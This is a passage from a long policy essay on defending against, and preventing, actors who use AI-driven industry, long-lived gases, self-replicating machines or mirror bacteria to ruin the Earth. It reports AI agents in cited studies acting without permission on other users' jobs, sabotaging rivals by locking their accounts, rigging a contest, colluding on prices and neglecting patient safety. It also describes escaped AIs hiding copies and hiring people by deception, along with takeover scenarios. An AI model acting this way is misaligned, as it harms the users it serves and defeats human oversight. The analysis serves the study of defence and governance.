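Superior numbers help most against a large industry. In the race described earlier, the defector starts with 1% of the world's output and grows at 0.8 a year, while everyone else grows at 0.4. By an old military rule of thumb, attackers need about three times the defenders' strength at the point of attack. If output is a rough guide to military strength, the others keep an advantage of at least three to one for almost nine years. If only countries with a fifth of the world's output are willing to fight, that advantage lasts less than five years.

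The others could use missiles to destroy many of the defector's power plants, mines and chemical works without defeating its whole army, because these sites are large and can't move. But self-replicating industry grows back. If it doubles every 14 months, it needs 14 months to recover from the loss of half its plants and just under four years to recover from the loss of 90%. Air strikes would therefore only delay the threat. To end it, the others would have to keep striking or occupy the defector's territory.

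Defeating the defector would end only the threats that need constant upkeep, such as waste heat and cooling particles. It wouldn't remove a long-lived gas from the atmosphere, and bombing the laboratory that released a mirror bacterium wouldn't kill the bacteria that had already escaped.

The law may also limit what the others can do. The Existential Risk Observatory, in an analysis written partly with AI, points out that an AI that obeys its owner normally has to obey the law too, because the owner is liable for what it does. An escaped AI can break into computers, spend stolen money and hire people under false pretences. The defenders have other advantages, such as public trust and the help of the authorities. But if a careless defector's factories are legal where they stand, foreign police have no right to close them, and the others would need a new law, the defector's consent or a war.

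### Nuclear weapons and hiding places

A defector with nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy cities if anyone attacked its power plants. The others would have to weigh that immediate loss against a forecast of ruin some years away, and they might well decide to wait. Each year they waited, the defector's industry would more than double.

Missile defence might free them from this choice, but it gets harder as both sides build more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use a simple formula for missiles fired at a warship. The expected number of hits is

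S = Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a missile hits the ship if no interceptor stops it. The same formula gives a rough idea of a nuclear attack. Suppose the defector fires 100 warheads that never miss, and the others fire two interceptors at each, with a 70% chance of success per interceptor. About nine warheads get through. If both sides have ten times as many weapons, about 90 get through. To expect less than one hit, the others need four interceptors per warhead in the smaller attack and six in the larger.

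A majority that owns most of the world's industry could perhaps afford six interceptors. But the formula assumes that interceptors fail independently, and a decoy that fools one would probably fool the others. Even one warhead that got through could destroy a large city.

A defector can't hide an industry large enough to heat the Earth, so secrecy mainly helps someone who needs only a laboratory, or an AI that has escaped its owner. Suppose an escaped AI has left 100 copies of itself on computers around the world, and the others have a 99% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, they have only a 37% chance of finding all 100. A surviving copy would still need to acquire equipment and helpers before it could do any physical damage, which gives the others more chances to catch it.

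In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because people wouldn't trust them with the power to do so. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this, and thinks that only extreme measures might, such as preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct. The second would leave the world at the mercy of the defenders' AI.

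### The offence-defence balance

Once the harm is spreading, the others have to block it wherever it goes. How hard this is depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker gains by spending a given amount. If the defender must spend $3 million for every $1 million the attacker spends, the balance strongly favours attack.

A defender must cover every point while an attacker needs only one gap, so many people expect attackers to have the advantage. The Existential Risk Observatory states this as a theorem: if the attacker can win in a single domain, and that domain is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. The same applies to ruining the environment, since perfect protection against runaway industry would not stop a runaway organism. But the theorem doesn't show that any such domain exists, and it treats the defender's gaps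 as fixed, when a richer defender can close them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show how this could reverse the balance. In one of their models, a computer system has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them at random. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't also found and repaired. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of usable flaws is

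S = A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither side has found them all. The table gives the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, more searching helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, because fewer flaws are left to repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The Maginot Line, a chain of French forts, covered only part of the border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany went around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

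For the balance to shift in this way, it is enough that four conditions hold:

- At low spending, the attacker can find gaps.
- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably breaks the third condition, because interceptors packed closely enough to leave no gaps would get in one another's way.

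Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but the conditions are useful for judging defences against mirror bacteria. Covering every point would take a plausible amount of material. A one-gram sensor on every square metre of land would come to about 150 million tonnes, less than a tenth of the weight of steel the world makes in a year. The second condition is harder to meet, because a sensor only detects the bacteria, and nobody has a treatment that would clear them from a square metre of forest soil without killing everything else in it.

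Self-replication also makes gaps in the defense worse. The models have only one round, so an attacker who gets through a gap does a certain amount of damage and stops, whereas bacteria that get through keep multiplying. A treatment that killed 99.9% of them everywhere would set them back by only ten doublings. If they doubled every week, the defenders would have to repeat the treatment every ten weeks just to keep the number of bacteria level.

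### Buterin's case for the defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is much more hopeful about defence. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In it, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then, in mid-2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

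Buterin objects that only one side in this story benefits from the new technology. If the strongest AI can turn the world's fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to equip people's buildings with sensors, filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs.

Buterin also roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut it 18-fold. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so this would bring the number down to one or fewer and outbreaks would die out. But Buterin's overall estimate is a 10- to 20-fold reduction, and measles would still spread at the low end of that range.

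The argument has three preconditions. Local authorities must run their own physical security, and at least some of them must be independent of the attacker. The attacker must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants to build defences. These conditions are hard to meet in a world that one AI already runs, but easier if everyone else's AI is aligned. Even then, a flaw shared by many copies of the same model could disable all those copies at once.

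One reply is that a country can withstand an attack and still lose the war. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still be defeated by robot armies from the world's two largest economies. This reply is strong if the attacker controls most of the world's industry, as Consensus-1 does. It is much weaker if the attacker is a defector with 1% of it, because the others would have the bigger armies for years. Buterin accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, but also aims for less than victory, since even a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter it.

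Buterin's defences, such as filters and lamps, keep people alive indoors but don't protect crops, forests or the air outside. If people can survive only behind filters, their environment is no longer habitable. Buterin says that the biological defences don't cover mirror life, but doubts that it could give an attacker a sudden, clean victory and expects people to find a matching defence. Mirror life would probably be too slow for a sudden victory, as Buterin says, but a defector who wants to ruin the Earth, or doesn't care whether that happens, doesn't need one.

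### Machines that hunt other machines

Outdoor defences would have to go wherever the threat goes. In the 1980s, Drexler proposed an active shield against dangerous replicators, a kind of immune system for the whole biosphere. Freitas later tried to work out what such a shield would require.

Freitas says the defenders have a third advantage, besides preparation and the relative ease of breaking a machine. Their machines only have to fight, while attacking machines that are still multiplying must also copy themselves and stay hidden. Once the attacking machines stop copying themselves and start destroying, only preparation remains fully effective.

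To hold a population of attackers steady, the defenders need a mass of machines of at least

M(defenders) = (t/τ) × M(attackers)

where t is the time a defender takes to find and disable one attacker, and τ is the time an attacker takes to copy itself. If finding and disabling takes 10 seconds and copying takes 1,000, the defenders need only 1% of the attackers' mass. If it takes a day, they need 86 times the attackers' mass. The hopeful result therefore depends mostly on how fast the defenders can find their targets.

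Freitas designed a net around the whole Earth to catch machines that float in the air and block the sunlight. A million launch sites, about one per town, would each send up 88 kilograms of tiny robots carrying pieces of mesh. The robots would sweep the entire atmosphere in about 24 hours. But the attackers in this scenario multiply by e, about 2.7, every 46 minutes. If the net missed one in a million, the survivors would restore the original population in under 11 hours, before the sweep had finished.

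Freitas expected that several sweeps might be needed and suggested a finer operation with 10,000 times as much mesh, which could filter the whole atmosphere every 15 minutes. Each pass would then need to catch only a little over a quarter of the attackers to stay ahead of them. The mesh alone would weigh about 44 million tonnes, and someone would have to make it before the attack began.

In a 2000 essay for *Wired*, Bill Joy argued that such a shield would be as dangerous as the threat it was meant to stop. He warned that nothing could prevent it from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the biosphere. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research instead.

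Freitas's design partly answers this, because the defending machines ideally wouldn't copy themselves, so a faulty batch could do harm but couldn't multiply. The whole fleet for the 24-hour sweep would weigh less than a fifth of a milligram per square metre of the Earth's surface. A malfunction is less worrying than someone hostile taking control of the machines. Anyone who controlled Freitas's 10²¹ cell-inspecting robots would have an excellent weapon.

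Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that giving up the research would be more dangerous than continuing it. They expect that a ban would fail and would slow down the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. They report that by late 2003 Joy was also talking about giving "the good guys a head start". Their argument is good if attackers will build their machines anyway, but much weaker for something that only a few laboratories could make and nobody needs. Freitas and Merkle favour banning the most dangerous kinds of machine while allowing the safe ones.

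A virus that infects mirror bacteria might be easier to build than any of these machines, because someone who could make a mirror bacterium could probably make a mirror virus too. The virus couldn't copy itself in ordinary cells, which would remove much of Joy's worry. But viruses rarely wipe out the bacteria they infect, which is why the oceans are full of both. A mirror virus might therefore make mirror bacteria rarer without eliminating them.

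### Taking a gas out of the air

Nobody can block a gas once it has mixed into the atmosphere, so the others would have to remove it or live with it. The longest-lasting gases are fluorine compounds. Carbon tetrafluoride, for example, lasts more than 50,000 years, according to *Efficient and stable catalytic hydrolysis of perfluorocarbon enabled by SO2-mediated proton supply* (2026), because its carbon-fluorine bonds are extremely strong. Chemists can break it down with catalysts in factory exhaust. *Autocatalytic degradation of the extremely potent greenhouse gas SF6* (2025) describes how they can also destroy sulphur hexafluoride, a similar gas used in electrical equipment, in an alcohol solution.

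In both cases the gas is still concentrated. If a defector released the 300 million tonnes of the RAND scenario, each tonne would be spread through 17 million tonnes of air. Carbon dioxide is already expensive to capture, and each tonne of it is spread through only about 1,600 tonnes of air.

Removing 90% of the gas would mean filtering the equivalent of 2.3 atmospheres, since some of the air would pass through more than once. If a filter caught every molecule of the gas and let air through as easily as today's carbon dioxide collectors do, the fans would need at least 50 exajoules a year for 20 years. That is about 8% of the energy the world uses now, which an automated economy could easily spare, but no such filter exists. If the only way to destroy the gas was to heat the air to 1,000 °C, and none of the heat could be reused, the job would take about 20,000 times the energy the world now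 uses in a year.

Research on gases that are easier to remove is not very encouraging. *Atmospheric Removal of Nitrous Oxide* (Sawyer, 2026) reviewed ways to remove nitrous oxide, which is much easier to break down than the RAND gas and nearly nine times as plentiful by weight as that gas would be. No method yet meets all four of the review's criteria: it must work technically, benefit the climate, be socially and environmentally acceptable, and have a plausible cost. Work on methane removal was also at an early stage in 2022, and *Solar Driven Gas Phase Advanced Oxidation Processes for Methane Removal* called scale the fundamental challenge.

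Machines that remove carbon dioxide exist, but they capture only a tiny fraction of what the world emits, and they need roughly 5 to 10 gigajoules of energy per tonne. Burning coal releases about 10 gigajoules for each tonne of carbon dioxide it produces, so removing a coal-burning defector's emissions could take an amount of energy equal to most of what the defector had gained. That energy would have to come from a cleaner source. The others would be much richer than people are today, so they might manage this over several decades.

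### Reflecting sunlight to buy time

The others could cool the Earth much sooner than they could clean the air. Particles in the stratosphere would begin to have an effect within a year. They would have to offset about 1 to 3% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs to cancel the 2 to 7 watts per square metre that 300 million tonnes of gas might add. The earlier estimate of $100 billion a year was for offsetting 2.5 watts, so offsetting 7 would probably cost several hundred billion. A rich world could afford that, but building the aircraft would take years.

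A single capable country could afford to cool the Earth for everyone by reflecting sunlight. The same low cost makes a free driver dangerous, but it would be useful here. However, someone would have to keep the aircraft flying until the gas was gone, which for carbon tetrafluoride could take tens of thousands of years. Stopping sooner would cause a termination shock, in which the Earth warms rapidly. Reflecting sunlight therefore makes most sense as a way to keep people alive while engineers invent a filter that can remove the gas from the air.

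It would delay the warming from waste heat only briefly if the industry kept growing. If the others cancelled the first 4 watts per square metre, an industry that doubled every 14 months would add another 4 watts per square metre in the next 14 months.

If the defector has cooled the Earth too much, the others could try to warm it again, for example with a greenhouse gas that breaks down quickly. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, 2018) concludes that developing such methods would face considerable practical obstacles, and warns that rival systems for cooling and warming could lead to dangerous brinkmanship. If the others were strong enough, grounding the defector's aircraft would be simpler.

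### Seed stores and sealed refuges

Some of what a defector destroyed could be regrown from stored seeds. The seed vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen holds more than a million samples of crop seeds, typically about 500 seeds each. Scientists have already used it to restore one collection, after the war in Syria cut them off from their seed bank near Aleppo. They withdrew the duplicates they had stored in the vault, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and sent fresh seed back.

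Restoring a whole harvest would take much longer. If each wheat seed yields 30 and farmers replant everything, it would take eight or nine harvests to turn 500 seeds into enough to sow all the world's wheat fields. Most people would starve long before then unless they had other food.

Wild species are much harder to restore. Zoos and laboratories keep frozen animal cells, but from only a small fraction of all species, and nobody can rebuild a rainforest from stored samples. Even if every species were stored, trees would need centuries to grow back. Stored samples are also useless while the cause of the damage remains. For example, seeds planted in soil full of mirror bacteria might become infected.

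The last resort is a sealed refuge. Crops turn only about 2% of the light they receive into food, and lamps waste about half their electricity, so growing one person's food indoors takes roughly 10 kilowatts. A refuge for 5,000 people would need 50 megawatts to grow its food, the output of a small power station. Feeding all eight billion people this way would take about four times the energy the world uses now. An automated economy might produce that much energy within a few years, but it would also have to build the shelters.

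Nobody has shown that a refuge could last for generations. In 1991, eight people began a two-year stay sealed inside Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona. The oxygen inside fell from 21% to about 14%, and the operators had to pump in more. Submarines and space stations keep their crews alive more reliably, but they depend on supplies and spare parts from outside.

Only one refuge needs to last until the outside is safe for humanity to avoid extinction. If each of 100 refuges had only a 5% chance of lasting that long, and those chances were independent, the chance that at least one would make it would be more than 99%. But refuges built to the same design might all fail for the same reason.

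Even in the greenhouse gas scenario that Vermeer described in Scientific American, a refuge with its own cooling might survive the heat. Its residents would have to maintain the refuge for as long as the gas lasted, or until someone found a way to remove it.

### Which defences work against which threats?

In this table, "shown" means that people have done or measured something of the kind, at least on a small scale. "Conjecture" means that the claim rests on calculation or on technology nobody has built.

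| Threat | Stop the defector | Block the harm | Repair or outlive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat from runaway industry | Shown: the heat ends when the machines stop. Conjecture: the others could defeat an automated, nuclear-armed state. | Conjecture: reflected sunlight could offset a few watts per square metre, but continued growth would soon overwhelm it. | Shown: the Earth radiates extra heat away. Conjecture: ice sheets and species could recover in time. |
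| Long-lived greenhouse gas | Shown: a willing government can close illegal factories, as with CFC-11. Conjecture: others could force an unwilling one. | Shown: nobody can confine a gas once it has mixed into the air. | Shown: factories can destroy concentrated gas. Conjecture: anyone could filter it out of the whole atmosphere or hide its warming for centuries. |
| Too many cooling particles | Shown: the particles fall out within a year or two. Conjecture: the others could ground a superpower's fleet. | Conjecture: a short-lived warming gas could cancel the cooling. | Shown: sunlight returns. Conjecture: food would last until the next good harvest. |
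| Self-replicating machines | Conjecture: after a release, defeating the defector wouldn't stop the machines. | Conjecture: prepared defensive machines could outpace them. | Shown: crops can regrow from stored seed. Conjecture: wild ecosystems could too. |
| Mirror bacteria | Conjecture: after a release, defeating the defector wouldn't stop the bacteria. | Shown: filters remove ordinary bacteria from indoor air. Conjecture: anything could clear mirror bacteria from soil and wildlife. | Shown: people can live in sealed habitats for a year or two. Conjecture: they could do so for generations. |

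## Could defection be prevented in advance?

Stopping somebody from making a mirror bacterium would be far easier than clearing it from the soil afterwards. People have proposed four main ways to prevent defection. Aligned AIs could negotiate agreements for their owners. Governments could ban a few especially dangerous acts, or limit who may hold the most capable AI. Rival states could threaten to sabotage one another's dangerous projects.

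### Agreements brokered by AI

If a race would ruin everybody, there should be a deal that leaves every owner better off, and a capable AI should be able to find it. One reader of Critch's Production Web story asked why the AI managers wouldn't arrange such a deal themselves. An automated chief executive could warn its board, propose a way to coordinate, and approach the other companies, where many AIs would be working on similar plans.

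Critch gave several reasons for doubt in the same discussion. An AI can serve its own board well without being good at bargaining with other boards. The boards might fail to reach a deal even if each wants the others to slow down, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Simple aims such as higher production are also easier to agree on than complicated ones such as protecting what people value. And if humans lose control gradually, no single step may alarm leaders enough to make them negotiate. Critch put the chance of such a race between two or more cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more.

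Christiano agreed that alignment doesn't automatically make an AI a good negotiator. But another reader pointed out that aligned AIs could research bargaining themselves. Shulman added that only a few parties need to agree. By Shulman's figures, the United States, its main allies and China had about two-fifths of the world's output, enough to force a slowdown on smaller actors.

These replies assume that an AI good enough to run an army or an economy would also be good at dealing with other AIs. A sceptic in the discussion worried that leaders would assume the same after seeing their systems excel at other work, and would hand over negotiations the systems couldn't manage. Researchers have begun to test that assumption on small problems.

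### What happens when each user has an agent

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of AI agents, each serving a different user, with a single agent serving all the users. It tested five recent models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In each setting, the users competed for something scarce, such as computing time or appointments at a full clinic, but had room to compromise. The table gives results for one of the five models, Claude Opus 5.

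| Setting (and measure) | Separate agents that can talk | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget (share of best possible value) | 30% | 64% | Above the single agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Merging code before a deadline (share of best feasible value) | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Urgent clinic bookings (patients handled successfully) | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

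In the fourth setting, users placed a group order or booked a trip together, and one of them made a particular request. The single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the separate agents.

The separate agents failed in different ways. In the computing test, many did nothing as the group grew. With four users, 66% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 5 took some action, but only 10% did with sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only about half to two-thirds of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request 73% of the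 time with the block, compared with 46% when the same cases were rerun without it.

These are poor results for systems that might have to negotiate over the atmosphere. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the single agent could see every user's request, and states would never give one negotiator all their secrets. The stakes were also tiny. But most of the fixes resemble what a treaty can provide: an agreed order of priorities, someone in charge, and a duty to hear the others before doing something that can't be undone.

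### Who checks the whole system?

Agents can also neglect safety when they share a goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that groups of individually aligned agents can act in misaligned ways, for example by completing unethical or illegal tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues later investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026).

In one of their tests, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, an average of at least $1,080 per patient across all 100.

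A team of one manager and eight programmers chose money more often than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. But greater capability didn't always widen the gap. In a second test, where agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

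Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after one part of the software, and the teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole, notice that it endangered patients, or fix it if they noticed. Averaged over the models, the single agent led by about 24 points, which fell to 4 after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because another AI judged the behaviours from the transcripts and already knew each run's outcome. In the recommender test, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

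Reviews and group chats didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's work. If the same is true of countries, two hundred governments that each police their own factories might all overlook the total heat or gas those factories release. They would need someone to add it up and order cuts.

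### Can rival AIs make peace?

The most hopeful evidence comes from a harsher experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Every model tested soon began sabotaging its rivals, for instance by locking their accounts. Most runs with older models ended by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked out the others.

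Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and accept the result. The agent that wanted the programming language Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. An owner might object to an AI that settled disputes this way, but an AI that never gave up any of its owner's demands couldn't make many deals.

AIs can also reach agreements that harm everyone else. When Anthropic put three to eight agents in charge of competing shops, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round if they could talk privately, and matched one another's prices even when they couldn't talk privately. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents built on the same model all chose the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time. A treaty negotiated by copies of one model might therefore collapse all at once.

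Newer models seem to be getting better at this, so Critch's doubts may not hold for long. In the best case, aligned AIs would find a deal, explain it to their owners and inspect one another's factories without leaking commercial secrets. A bigger problem is that a deal works only on people who want what it offers. Say a careless owner expects to earn $1 billion from a project that would cost everyone else $1 trillion. The others could pay the owner $2 billion to cancel it, and both sides would gain. But a malicious owner might take the money and carry on in secret. If other people learned of the payment, they might also invent dangerous projects just to be paid to abandon them.

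### Bans on a few dangerous acts

A narrow ban covers only acts that could ruin the Earth and leaves the rest of AI and industry unrestricted. Candidates include making mirror bacteria, building machines that can copy themselves outdoors, and storing large amounts of long-lived greenhouse gases. Nobody needs the first two, so they are much easier to give up than coal or oil.

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and China and India at first stayed out because they expected to need cheap refrigerators. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

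Trade measures made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Members stopped buying the banned chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them. They also agreed not to import non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these measures by showing that it kept to the limits anyway.

To see why this draws in holdouts, let c be what it costs a country to join, T what it would lose if it could no longer trade these goods with anyone, and m the members' share of that trade. Joining pays when

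m × T > c

If joining costs $100 million and losing all the trade would cost $400 million, the country gains by joining once members account for more than a quarter of the trade. Every new member raises that share and makes joining more attractive to the remaining countries. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett considered the trade restrictions essential to the treaty's success.

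In 1990, the members lowered c by setting up a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the example above, a fund that covered half the cost would halve the tipping point to an eighth of the trade. Developing countries have as many seats as rich countries on the committee that runs the fund, and those that used little of the chemicals also got ten extra years to comply. Because the fund paid for converting real factories, it gave countries less reason to invent threats, though some companies later produced more HFC-23 to collect payments for destroying it.

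The same incentives could work on a careless defector, but only while it needs to trade. Self-replicating industry would push T towards zero, because a country that makes everything itself loses little when others stop selling to it. Governments would therefore have to agree on trade measures before the automated economies became self-sufficient.

### Where to draw the line

A ban could set a maximum stock of greenhouse gases. If each of 200 countries could store 100,000 tonnes of the long-lived gases, together they could hold 20 million tonnes, a fifteenth of the amount in the RAND scenario. Even if all of it escaped, it would warm the Earth by only about 0.1 to 0.35 °C. The limit would have to apply to countries rather than firms, since 10,000 firms with 100,000 tonnes each would hold more than three times the RAND amount.

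Rules on self-replication could use Drexler's distinction, allowing factories that need purified chemicals and outside power but banning machines that can get their materials and energy from their surroundings. Inspectors could check whether a design stops working without the supplied chemicals and power. The rule for mirror bacteria would be simpler still, because it could ban them entirely.

A narrow ban would not suit waste heat, because no single power plant is dangerous. The world would need a limit on the total and a way to share it. If governments accepted one extra watt per square metre, or about 0.75 °C of warming, people could use about 25 times as much energy as they do now from fuels such as coal, uranium or deuterium. Divided equally, that is 64 kilowatts per person instead of today's 2.5. An economy that doubled every 14 months would reach this limit in less than five and a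 half years. After that, countries that kept to the limit would have to give up further growth, while a defector could keep growing.

The main weakness of any ban is that people can break it in secret. Illegal producers of CFC-11 broke the Montreal Protocol for years just to make cheaper foam. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. That treaty has no inspectors, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, by 2023. But Syria's forces used chemical weapons again after the country joined the convention in 2013. A small laboratory run by AI would be easier to hide than either country's programme.

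### Limits on who holds the most capable AI

If secret laboratories are hard to find, governments could try to keep most people from getting the AI needed to run them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced AI chips much as governments track uranium, for example by monitoring shipments and building location features into the chips. Developers would guard their models against theft and block malicious requests.

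Restricting a technology can work better than people expect. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. AI is harder to restrict, because a thief can copy a finished model in hours, while uranium is heavy and enriching it takes a large plant. Anyone can already download models that are only months behind the best.

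Chip controls would also weaken as AI became cheaper to train. If the cost of training a given system fell by two-thirds every year, a $1 billion project would cost about $17,000 ten years later. In a discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, one reader argued that a ten-year limit would eventually require governments to confiscate powerful personal computers, block encrypted traffic and inspect one another's secret military sites. The reader thought no government would accept these measures. Another reader replied that even a one-year pause would be very valuable. A short delay could give enough time to set up inspections or build monitoring stations, but it wouldn't keep a dangerous capability scarce for a century.

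Mass surveillance would produce many false alarms. If governments monitored two billion computers with a test that wrongly flagged one harmless machine in a thousand, they would accuse about two million innocent owners. They could avoid most of these false alarms by watching only large data centres, chip factories and laboratories that handle dangerous materials, but they would then miss anyone who didn't need such facilities.

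### One enforcer or several?

One actor could instead hold the most capable AI alone and stop everybody else. It could act quickly, and nobody could outgrow it. The reader who objected to long-term limits favoured something like this within one country. A single national project would develop advanced AI in a laboratory with no outside access and use it for safety research and defences against biological weapons. The reader admitted that somebody might steal the model, use it to develop weapons, or discover a much cheaper training method that could then leak.

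The enforcer could also defect. If it has the same illustrative 0.1% chance of defecting in a year as any other actor, and nobody could stop a dominant enforcer that defected, then there is a 0.1% chance each year that the enforcer defects and cannot be stopped.

| Holders of the most capable AI | Attempts the others stop | Chance of a successful defection in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 18% |
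| 9 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 8.6% |
| 1 | None | 9.5% |

On these numbers, a dominant enforcer is safer than 200 holders but about ten times as dangerous as nine that can stop 99% of one another's attempts. In general, n holders who each stop a share s of the others' attempts together are safer than one when

s > 1 − 1/n

Nine holders would have to stop more than 89% of attempts, and 200 would have to stop more than 99.5%. The result would change if the enforcer had a much lower p than everyone else, as its supporters presumably assume. But people who want to control the whole world's AI are not obviously safer than average, and they would have little reason to listen to anyone who noticed a mistake.

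The table also covers only damage to the Earth. A dominant enforcer could abuse its power without harming the environment, and a permanent dictatorship might be nearly as bad as the disaster it prevented. Sharing the power among a few holders would limit such abuse, but they might fight one another or agree to divide the gains, as the AI shopkeepers did. If the holders are a few governments, the strongest arrangement would probably let each inspect the others and prevent any of them from acting alone.

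### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree on inspections may still be able to deter one another. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could secretly degrade its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Rivals would have reason to do this whether they expected the state to control its AI or lose control of it.

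In the best case, every state expects this and none makes the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell one another in advance how they would respond to a bid, make their data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on the size of the punishment. Let G be what a state gains if its project succeeds, C what it loses if rivals sabotage the project, and s the chance that the sabotage works. The project stops being worthwhile when

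s > G/(G + C)

A state's losses from nuclear retaliation could be a hundred times what it hoped to gain by seeking dominance, so even a 1% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. Sabotage might destroy only some data centres. If dominance were worth ten times as much to the state as those data centres, sabotage would have to work at least 91% of the time to deter it.

Critics doubt that it would. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that states can't reliably judge a rival's progress, because counting chips and data centres may miss an advance in algorithms. A state might then attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) raised similar doubts. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), objected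 to waiting until AI was rapidly improving itself, since that threshold is vague and might come too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the alternatives look worse.

Some of these criticisms are weaker when MAIM is applied to runaway industry, which it was not designed for. An advance in algorithms may leave no trace outside a laboratory, but power plants that could overheat the Earth would be visible from orbit for years, and rivals could agree on a limit in gigawatts. Such plants would also be worth a lot to their owner, which makes C larger. The threat has almost no value against a small laboratory unless somebody finds the laboratory.

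A malicious defector who doesn't mind dying can't be deterred. Sabotage might stop them, but only if it worked before the release, and a nuclear-armed defector could retaliate.

### Which defectors would each method reach?

| Method | Careless | Malicious | Misled | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Payments may work | Has no reason to keep one | Other people's AIs can point out the mistake | May bargain, but nobody can hold it to a promise |
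| Narrow bans | Inspections and lost trade are costly | Has to hide and find suppliers | Has a clear rule to follow | Has to find suppliers without a legal identity |
| Fewer holders | Fewer careless people have the means | Fewer malicious people have the means | Makes mistakes rarer, but no easier to notice | Fewer systems can escape |
| Threatened sabotage | Has a lot to lose | Stops only if the sabotage works | May not know it has crossed a line | Can spread copies beyond any one target |

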